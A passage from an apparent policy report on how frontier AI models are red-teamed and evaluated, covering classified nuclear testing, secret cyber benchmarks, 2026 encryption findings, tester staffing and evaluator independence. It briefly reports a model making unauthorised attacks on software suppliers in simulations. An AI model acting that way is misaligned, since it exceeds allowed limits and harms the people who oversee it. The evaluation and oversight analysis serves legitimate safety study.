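The test results also depend on the list. They show that the classifier usually agrees with NNSA about prompts modelled on NNSA's examples. If NNSA left a warning sign off the list because it was too secret to share, the classifier could miss it and Anthropic would have no way of knowing.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has a more basic objection. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she calls the company's promise "security theater" because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal any. Phillips's design partly counters her argument, since the government thought a student's work from public sources was dangerous enough to suppress. But Anthropic's account of the project includes no results from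 NNSA's year of red teaming, so outsiders cannot tell how much nuclear weapons knowledge Claude had or how much the classifier was needed.

The partnership also depended on good relations with the government. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its uses of the company's technology, but did not say whether the nuclear tests would continue (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A company that loses this partner cannot hire a replacement, because no private firm can lawfully offer the same knowledge without the government's permission.

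### How much is secret in each area?

The four main risk areas differ greatly in how much a tester can learn without a clearance. This comparison is a rough judgement, based partly on who has supplied the tests so far:

| Risk | What governments keep secret | Where the open expertise is | Who can write most of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most details of weapon design | Universities and industry, for reactors and medicine | Government weapons specialists |
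| Biological | Some findings from weapons and defence programmes; intelligence about attackers | Universities, hospitals and biotechnology companies | Private specialists |
| Chemical | Some details of military programmes; intelligence about attackers | Universities and the chemical industry | Private specialists, with government help on military agents |
| Cyber | Intelligence agencies' tools, and software flaws they have not disclosed | Security firms, software companies and independent researchers | Private specialists, with government help on the most advanced attacks |

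System cards reflect this difference. For example, the one for Claude Opus 4.5 has ten sections of biological results and one short section on nuclear risk, according to Anthropic's table of contents. Companies can run even their most sensitive biological studies without the government. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a study in which Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards off. Two private contractors supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

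Biology tests also need secrecy, but the testers keep their questions private by choice. They can show the questions to any expert they trust without needing a clearance, and they can explain to a company exactly what its model got right.

Unclassified expertise may become less sufficient as models improve. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. University scientists know a great deal about existing diseases but less about what a state weapons programme would find difficult, which officials with access to intelligence may be better placed to judge.

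Much cyber testing is unclassified. Anthropic, for example, reported Claude Opus 5's results on five named tests of hacking ability and on the UK institute's cyber ranges. Classified knowledge helps mainly when a tester wants to know whether a model has matched an intelligence agency's methods. An agency can compare the model's work with its own tools, which it would not show to a contractor without a clearance.

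### The encryption discoveries of 2026

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. In private conversations that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US center that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break this encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

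VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all three companies paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published a day later, cites two unnamed sources who say they all did. One source said Anthropic had held off since October.

The public heard about the problem on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). This newer kind of encryption is based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use, but did not name the systems.

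On the same day, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no immediate threat. *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that a separate joint statement also described no "immediate and widespread threat". A weakness that nobody can yet exploit may still be urgent because, as the NSA pointed out, adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. But outsiders could not judge how urgent it was, because they did not know which systems were weak or how much an attack would cost. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not yet give all the details.

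Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December about the weaknesses, which their researchers had separately found while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates, and have limited who can see the findings. They said they test models' code-breaking ability to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time to act.

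Company researchers made these discoveries, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they needed classified knowledge. The NSA's knowledge becomes valuable afterwards, because the agency can work out which government networks are exposed and may know whether a foreign service has found the same weakness.

The NSA is now considering much tighter control. According to Geo News, it has shared proposed rules with the companies. The rules would require US clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit what commercial users can do. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and the rules would treat part of mathematics more like nuclear weapons. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

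Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the government is right to make these decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort is bound to fail because foreign AI companies can do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the sources said the pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A pause gives defenders time only until someone else makes the same discoveries, which would not be long if the lead is 90 days.

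A pause could also weaken testing. Reuters describes the suspended work as research, but the companies found the weaknesses through tests of new models. If those tests have stopped too, a company could release a model without knowing how good it is at breaking codes.

### What secrecy costs

Secret tests can contain mistakes that nobody outside notices. When the UK institute published its Zero Energy results, it disclosed that a setup error had given the models a head start, so readers could adjust their conclusions. If the classified cyber benchmark set up under Executive Order 14409 has a similar flaw, only people with clearances could find it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the problem is worse because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

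Companies may also not learn why the government considers a model too dangerous. If an agency tells a developer only that its model is too good at hacking, the developer cannot tell whether to filter a few kinds of request, retrain the model or restrict who can use it, and it has no basis for disputing the result. According to VandeHei, the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several models, and its reasons for keeping this quiet are not entirely clear. Other companies cannot learn from these private decisions, even if their own models have the same problem.

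### Reasons for secrecy, and possible compromises

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. A list of its nuclear questions would show which facts matter most. The answers to a hard cyber test might reveal tools the NSA uses, or flaws it has not yet helped anyone fix. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data and make the test useless. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials in the encryption case feared China could steal the companies' work, and notes that the companies are in charge of their own security.

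None of this requires hiding how a test works. An agency could publish the number of questions, how experts marked them, how well humans did, which version of the model it tested and how uncertain the score is. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gave much of this information for SecureBio's virology questions without revealing the questions themselves. An agency might have to leave out the human baseline if that would reveal how good its staff are, but the rest would let outsiders spot many design errors.

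The NNSA project shows one way to help companies fix problems found in a secret test. The agency kept its findings and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could act on. Writing such a list takes time and loses detail, but it is far more useful than telling the company only whether its model passed. Companies could learn more through employees with security clearances. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* provides for cleared engineers to help the government use the company's models and for cleared safety researchers to be involved. The agreement concerns military use, but similar staff could discuss a failed test with the agency that ran it, if the company can find enough people with clearances.

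The Federation of American Scientists proposes that outside checking be done by research centres that the government funds but does not run directly, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, and the centres might hesitate to criticise the NSA because they work for the Defense Department, which includes it. They could still catch technical errors that the NSA had missed.

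Some secrets also need protection for only a limited time, whereas the design of a nuclear weapon stays dangerous for as long as anyone can build one. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027. Most other organisations may take much longer. Once they have moved too, the companies could publish their methods with far less risk, and independent cryptographers could check whether the pause had been justified.

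## Where do skilled testers come from?

A red team needs several kinds of expert. Machine learning engineers connect the model to tools, adjust its instructions and notice when a low score results from the test set-up. Specialists in offensive security, who break into computers with the owner's permission, can tell a clumsy attack from a dangerous one. Biologists and chemists judge whether a laboratory procedure would work. Test designers turn a feared harm into tasks that someone can score, and statisticians work out how many attempts the team needs to tell a real difference from chance.

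In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight openings, including one for a software engineer on its chemistry and biology team. At least four were open invitations to register interest, which suggests that the institute hires good candidates whenever it finds them.

In nuclear testing, weapons specialists with clearances are the scarcest people, because the law bars everyone else from the work. In the other areas, test designers may be the scarcest. Most of the mistakes that testers disclosed in 2026 were in the design or set-up of a test: the head start in Zero Energy, the label left in OpenAI's protein test, and the browser without its usual protections. Better hackers or biologists would not necessarily have prevented them. This evidence is biased, though, because a team can report a faulty set-up once it notices it, while a team with no virologist may never learn what it missed.

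### Staff, budgets and pay

| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (June 2026) | Roughly 30 in total (August 2026) |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million (November 2026) | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a loan (fiscal 2026) |
| Proposed or new money | An extra £120 million (October 2026) | $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Pay | £230,000 to £240,000 for the chief research officer; £100,000 to £162,500 for the director (June 2026) | $195,200 at the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington (2025) |

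The British staff and pay figures come from the AI Security Institute's job adverts for *Chief Research Officer* and *Director AISI*. The two roles lead the institute together, but it offers the chief research officer at least £67,500 more, so it clearly expects technical people to be harder to attract. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute pays less than the private sector.

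The extra £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gives no period for spending it. The same package includes £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and will probably try to hire some of the same biologists.

The American loan explains why press reports disagree about the center's budget. According to the think tank IFP, Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million over two years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* notes that the $10 million from Congress had not changed for three years. In that time, the number of companies the center had agreements with rose from two to five.

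IFP estimates that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million a year, and that a version able to do everything assigned to it in the president's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The White House prepared its $27 million request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

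More funding would not automatically attract skilled testers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that testers could easily earn more in the private sector. IFP thinks the center would have to pay senior researchers more than the ordinary federal maximum, which special hiring powers allow.

METR and Apollo Research do important work with very few people. METR's three exercises inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, two of them with Redwood Research, took about 12 person-weeks on site in total. Apollo's six people at OpenAI will put in roughly 100 person-weeks over four months. Company teams are harder to compare by person-weeks because so much of their work is automated. For instance, OpenAI's figure for the computing used to search for weaknesses in Astra's safeguards doesn't show how many people ran the search.

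### Hiring quickly enough

The people the UK institute wants to hire are used to starting a new job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates government hiring and normally requires an open competition. In 2024 the institute asked for an exception, arguing that it could not find the skills it needed elsewhere in government. The commission began approving whole classes of job in advance. The institute can fill these jobs without a competition, as long as it gives candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and reports back to the commission.

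Such appointments are for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing as a 24-month temporary appointment from about April 2025. Faster hiring therefore brings more turnover, and a new head of testing may have to learn how the last one's tests work.

Security checks add a delay that recruiters cannot shorten. All the institute's posts require vetting, and according to its advert for a chief research officer, foreign candidates who need special approval may take longer to start. If a tester on a 24-month contract waited six months for clearance, a quarter of the contract would pass before they could see a classified result.

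The US center recruits through several routes, including ordinary federal posts and arrangements for guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Its larger problem in 2026 was keeping people, and it lost two directors. The Ukrainian report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites Washington Post sources who said officials had pushed out the first, Collin Burns, because he used to work at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The second, Chris Fall, gave no public reason for leaving, and ABC News reported in November that the head of NIST was still standing in for him. Three senior officials are reportedly bound for the White House, and their departure would reduce the staff by about a tenth.

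Britain has treated experience at an AI company as a qualification. The UK institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, and the think tank CEPA believes this helped companies trust it, though that leaves open whether such ties make testers lenient. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government that rules out their former employees has few experienced people to choose from.

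### Does only the NSA have the people?

Supporters of a larger role for the National Security Agency sometimes cite the skill of its staff. In May 2026 Representative Jim Himes called the agency "where our real computational brains are" (Defense One, 2026). He was arguing that it should have the best hacking tools, not that nobody else in government could test a model. The NSA advertises "the most exceptional and technically superior talent", but this is publicity rather than independent evidence of skill.

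The claim is plausible for the classified hacking benchmark, since few other agencies employ people who break into well-defended networks for a living. It is much less plausible for model testing in general. The Energy Department has the nuclear weapons specialists, and the NSA has no obvious advantage in biology. Even for cyber work, the government could look to places such as MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, two more of the research centers that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as outside checkers. Officials who wanted to keep testing in the Commerce Department made the opposite claim, that only the center had the right staff. The think tank CNAS (2025) had already urged the government to make the center its main home for technical AI expertise.

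The NSA's experts also have other work to do with these models. By August 2026 the agency was using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in foreign ones, according to press reports that DiMolfetta cites. Good hackers have less time for that work when they are testing new models.

### How many testers would a hub need?

Invented numbers make the argument about scarcity easier to follow. Five companies each release six models a year, and each release needs testing in three risk areas. Two testers spend three weeks on each area:

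5 companies × 6 releases × 3 areas × 2 testers × 3 weeks = 540 tester-weeks

At 45 working weeks a year, that is 12 full-time people. If four institutions each repeat everything, together they need 48, more than the US center's whole staff.

A hub would free up fewer than 36 of those people. Suppose the four are the companies' own teams (which together test every release once), a group of contractors, the UK institute and the US center. Because the companies need results during training, they will keep testing their own models whatever governments do. If only the two government bodies merged their work, that would free up 12 people.

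The calculation also leaves out the people who build the tests. IFP's budget for a fully equipped center includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. At that ratio, 12 testers would need about 22 colleagues to build and repair their tests.

| Arrangement | People who run tests | People who build tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
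| Four institutions, each with its own tests | 48 | 88 | 136 |
| Four institutions that share one set of tests | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| One hub | 12 | 22 | 34 |

About two-thirds of the saving comes from sharing the tests, which does not require a hub to run them. Inspect, a software tool, is already shared this way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that a common tool also cuts costs for new testing firms and gives them recruits who already know how to use it. But institutions keep their most sensitive tasks private, and a flaw in a shared test would mislead everyone who used it. These totals also don't show whether four separate teams would find more than a single team would.

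Test builders will probably stay busy revising their tests. IFP expects most tests to run for many years before they need major changes, which would free the builders for other work, but the quick defeat of Zero Energy makes that look optimistic.

Twelve testers would also be too few in a month with many releases. A biologist cannot do a hacker's job, so the hub would have four people in each area, enough to test two releases at a time. If thirty releases were spread evenly over the year, exactly two would be in testing at any time. If three companies had models ready in the same three weeks, the hub would need 18 people, or one company would have to wait.

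Short access makes this worse because the same work needs more people. Each area takes 30 person-days of work. With three weeks of access, two people could finish one area and six could finish all of them. The UK institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and finishing in that time would take seven or eight people per area, or about 23 for the model.

### Would a hub take people away from repairs?

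An engineer who can find a weakness in a model can often help fix it, but only the company can change the model. When a hub hires an engineer from a company, the company therefore has one fewer person to make repairs. This is a serious objection to hiring people who know how to train a model to behave well. It is a weaker objection to hiring virologists, statisticians and most hackers, who would be unlikely to spend their time retraining models if they stayed in industry.

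A few outside testers can also help the engineers who remain at a company by pointing them to problems they did not know about. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses related to biological weapons, and according to CEPA, OpenAI fixed all of them before the release. Nobody knows how many of these weaknesses the same testers would have found as OpenAI employees, so the example weakens the objection but does not settle it.

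Fixed terms also limit the loss. Kratsios wants skilled people to serve "tours of duty" at the US center, after which they could go back to a company knowing how government testers think.

The fear that a hub would leave experts idle has some basis, though the cause is usually political. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. In the meantime, the institute's staff could still build tests, study models already on the market and do other research, but they could not count on doing the work that most depends on early access. A gap between releases does much less damage, because testers can use the time to repair their tests.

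### How far can AI do the testing?

AI already does much of the work of running tests. No human attacker took part in the Zero Energy runs, and automated question sets need even less human attention. But Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that building the UK institute's tests had taken thousands of hours. In its first year, the institute evaluated only 16 models, about half as many as the invented hub would have to test.

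If AI took over two-thirds of the work of running tests in the example, the hub would need four testers instead of 12. It would still need the 22 builders, so the total would fall from 34 to 26, less than a quarter. AI could also reduce the number of builders needed. Both Astra models wrote their own tools while attacking Zero Energy, and a model that can do that could presumably write much of the software for a simulated network.

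Checking the results is harder to hand over to AI. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. AI can read those pages far faster than a person, but METR's investigators found their AI agents often unreliable at such analysis and still had to decide which findings to believe. Cheaper tests also mean more results to check, so a hub that runs ten times as many attacks may need additional experienced reviewers.

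Some testing work requires people, however capable the software is. A study of whether a model helps amateurs needs amateurs as participants. Someone with a security clearance has to take responsibility for judging a classified answer, and someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Automation may therefore ease the shortage of engineers but leave the shortage of cleared specialists and good test designers largely unchanged.

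Relying on AI testers would also make the hub depend on AI companies for testers as well as for access, because the most capable AI testers are themselves frontier models. Using one company's model to test another's would at least avoid having a model test itself.

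## Who is independent of whom?

Most testers need something from the companies they examine, such as a fee, access to a model or a future job. Many also depend on a government or a donor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. Few testers of frontier models fully meet that standard, so it helps to ask which influences each one faces.

### Six things to check

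Independence has six parts that an outsider can check:

- Money: who pays the tester, and could an unwelcome result reduce the payment?
- Choice of tests: who decides what to examine and what counts as a failure?
- Access: who can take it away?
- Publication: who can delay, edit or block the findings?
- Careers and personal ties: have the testers worked for the company, do they hope to, or do their friends and relatives work there?
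- Political direction: can a minister or a president steer the work?

A tester can do well on one part and badly on another. The usual position of each kind of tester looks like this:

| | Lab red team | Paid contractor | Non-profit evaluator | Government hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Salary from the company, often with shares | Fee from the company | Mostly grants | Public funds |
| Choice of tests | The company | The company sets the brief | The evaluator, within a scope the company accepts | The hub |
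| Access | The company can reassign its staff | Ends with the contract | The company can withdraw it | The company can withdraw it, unless a law says otherwise |
| Publication | The company decides | The contract decides | The two sides negotiate | The hub and its government decide |
| Careers and ties | Promotion depends on the company | The firm wants the next contract | Friends and former colleagues at the companies | Some staff come from the companies and may return |
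| Political direction | Indirect, through pressure on the company | Indirect, especially if the government is also a client | Little | Direct |

The Government Accountability Office, which tested four public chatbots for Congress, comes closer than any of these to passing all six. It chose its own scenarios, no company could keep it from using a publicly available product, and the White House does not run it. But it had the least access. A company's own staff have the most access and the least independence, and outsiders who want more access usually have to accept the company's terms.

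### Companies that choose their own examiners

A lab's red team has a reason to find little, because a serious finding can delay a launch that colleagues have spent months preparing and lower the value of the testers' own shares. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical shows that this incentive does not always determine the result. A contractor has no launch to protect, but it may lose its next contract if it reports a serious problem.

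A company's power to choose its evaluator causes a problem even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three firms offer to test a model, and one of them habitually runs shorter tests and finds fewer faults. If the company hires that firm, the public gets an honest report that is milder than the other two would have written. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies to decide when to hire an evaluator as well as which one.

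In its largest evaluation deal, Anthropic is paying a major customer to examine it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 18 September that the consulting firm Accenture would red team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

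Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. A pooled fund would help only if someone other than the company also chose the evaluator. If Anthropic paid into the fund and still picked Accenture, a stricter firm would have no better chance of getting the work.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. But it may now rely on Claude Code in its daily work, and its own planned investment gives it a reason to continue the partnership.

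### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic and named METR as an example. Critics objected almost immediately. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

METR itself provided some of the best evidence for the first charge. It had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

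Two days later, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported further ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies.

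METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

The reply addresses the concern about money well. It also means nobody was investigating a company while married to a member of its foundation's board. It does not address friendships or hopes of future access, and the defence that the field is small explains why the ties exist but does not make them harmless. Cutting every personal tie would not solve the problem of authority either, because Anthropic could still ask METR to leave.

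The critics also object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of its members worry about disasters caused by AI, so a commitment to the movement might make an evaluator too quick to see danger, whereas a tie to an AI company might make it too lenient. The same evaluator could make both mistakes on different subjects.

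In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) sees staff movement as another tie between evaluators and the industry. He traces how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if evaluators of BP and Shell were funded the same way. He also uses METR's own policy to criticize it. The policy asks staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

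This shows that METR's separation from the industry is less complete than "no funding from frontier labs" suggests. It does not show that a donor has influenced a finding, and some of METR's findings have been awkward for the companies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from November. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

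Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, with a link to METR's own disclosure, that one of the evaluators on that assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The assessment still publicly corrected the company despite this conflict of interest. Readers can't tell whether a team without the conflict would have gone further, partly because, as Brinsa complains, the public got the conclusion without most of the evidence.

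The main threat to non-profits' independence is their reliance on companies for access. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and names no evaluator, but because companies grant access voluntarily, the worry applies even to a group that takes no money from them. California passed laws in September that set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. These may make it easier to compare evaluators and spot conflicts of interest, but registration does not entitle an evaluator to further access.

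### What governments want from the tests

A government hub does not need a company's fees, but it needs the company's consent to test an unreleased model, so it too has a reason to be tactful. The UK institute has published results that a company might dislike, such as GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. But it keeps many results private, and outsiders can't check whether those are harsher.

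Governments may also want their own country's companies to win. The US center's recent public reports have been about Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it found to be behind the leading American closed models in cyber ability. A government that hopes to sell American AI abroad benefits from such a finding. The center may also have focused on these models because their weights are published, which makes them easier to test and involves fewer secrets. The UK institute helped assess Kimi K3, so that result is harder to dismiss as American salesmanship. The center has published much less about American models, where a bad result would hurt American companies.

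Britain's problem is different because most of the leading models are American. Its institute has fewer national champions to protect but depends more on foreign goodwill. In September, it went 17 days without new models at the White House's request, which showed that another government's wishes can affect a hub as much as its own government's.

The NSA has its own interest, because it also looks for weaknesses in foreign networks, reportedly with the help of one of Anthropic's models. If a model under test finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency could tell the software's maker, which would protect everyone who runs it, or keep the flaw secret as a way into other people's computers. The agency might also gain from a low threshold for covered models, because the government can then ask for more models before other trusted partners get them. The NSA therefore has more to gain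 from the abilities it measures than a civilian tester would, and the benchmark is secret, though none of this shows that the agency has misused a test.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects hardly any foreign governments to accept the NSA's verdict on an AI system they plan to use. If she is right, a company could pass the American test and still need someone else's approval before selling its model to a cautious ally.

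The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude made the government's position more awkward. Hickok quotes the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, boasting that his department "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever". The Commerce Department's center nevertheless kept its testing agreement with Anthropic. The June order then gave the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, a leading role in judging which models are covered. Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether the dispute had influenced an NSA decision to rate one of its models as dangerous, and its rivals might suspect a reconciliation if the NSA rated the model as harmless.

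Political direction can also affect a hub more openly, as the pause in the US center's public reports showed. A private evaluator can lose a contract or its access for annoying a company, but a president usually cannot replace its head or tell it to stop publishing. Private testers have a clear advantage over a government hub on this point, though they do worse on most others.

### An outside check on the NSA

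The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting the standard and judging models by it, even if the agency acts in good faith. A badly built benchmark might rate a dangerous model as safe, and the people best placed to notice would be the ones who had approved the benchmark.

As a remedy, it proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. The four centres it names have all worked on AI and cybersecurity and already deal with the agencies responsible for the benchmark. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud computing services.

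On the six parts of independence, these centres would be very independent of the companies, because they do not depend on developers' fees and have no stake in whether a model is covered. They would be less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that such a centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. People presume that this relationship allows the centre to give independent and objective advice. That is plausible when the agency simply wants the right answer to a technical question, but less so when the right answer would embarrass the agency. This is a risk here because the Defense Department would be choosing who assesses one of its own parts.

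A centre sponsored by another department might therefore be better. Twelve federal agencies sponsor or co-sponsor 42 of these centres, although few of the centres are likely to have the necessary clearances and skill in both AI and hacking.

The Federation thinks the added time and expense are manageable, partly because the centres already work under defence contracts. But if the review lasted 30 days and a centre needed ten of them, the agencies would have 20 days left for their own work, or the company would have to wait longer. A centre could instead check the benchmark for faults before any company submitted a model, and later review only close or disputed results. That would catch design errors with little delay or expense, but might miss mistakes made during a particular test.

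The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write public criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. At present, a bank or power company cannot tell how to qualify. Publishing the criteria would make it harder for officials to reward friendly companies with early access, and it need not reveal anything about the secret benchmark.

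### The Forum's five conditions

In September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five requests that offer a standard for judging private arrangements. Evaluators should be independent, which rules out ownership by frontier companies, other significant business with them, and payment that depends on the findings. Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions by suing them or threatening their funding. Evaluators should also get the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

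None of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI clearly meets all five:

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR appears to meet the minimum; Accenture does not, because of its other business | Unclear; Anthropic, a rival, invested in one of the four assessors in 2025 |
| Several kinds of expertise | Largely met: METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Partly met: four groups, but none assigned to biology or hacking |
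| Openness | Partly met: METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require redactions | Partly met: Transluce has published its terms but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| No retaliation | In doubt: METR has other funding, but Anthropic can end its access | In doubt: OpenAI need not renew the pilots |
| Access like a senior employee's | Closest: METR's team has employee-like access | Not met, by Transluce's own description |

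METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees have worked there since October with access that Anthropic compares to an employee's, and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Forum would allow this if the redaction process had a time limit and protected only a short list of interests, such as security and customers' sensitive information. If Anthropic redacted more than that, METR could publish a conclusion that nobody else could check.

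Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Almost any serious outside test would satisfy that pledge. The Forum's conditions are much more demanding, but no company has to follow them.

The Forum also has an interest here, because its letter calls on every frontier company to bring in evaluators, and its twelve members are research organisations that evaluate AI or work on how to do it. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. This is no reason to reject their advice, since people who evaluate AI know where evaluations go wrong, but other people should help write the rules.

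Bak-Coleman found several gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use. Its checklist covers jobs that evaluation staff hold at the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not a job that ended a month earlier or an offer to start a month later. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR credited a former OpenAI employee in a report evaluating OpenAI, but his recent job was not listed on the report's checklist.

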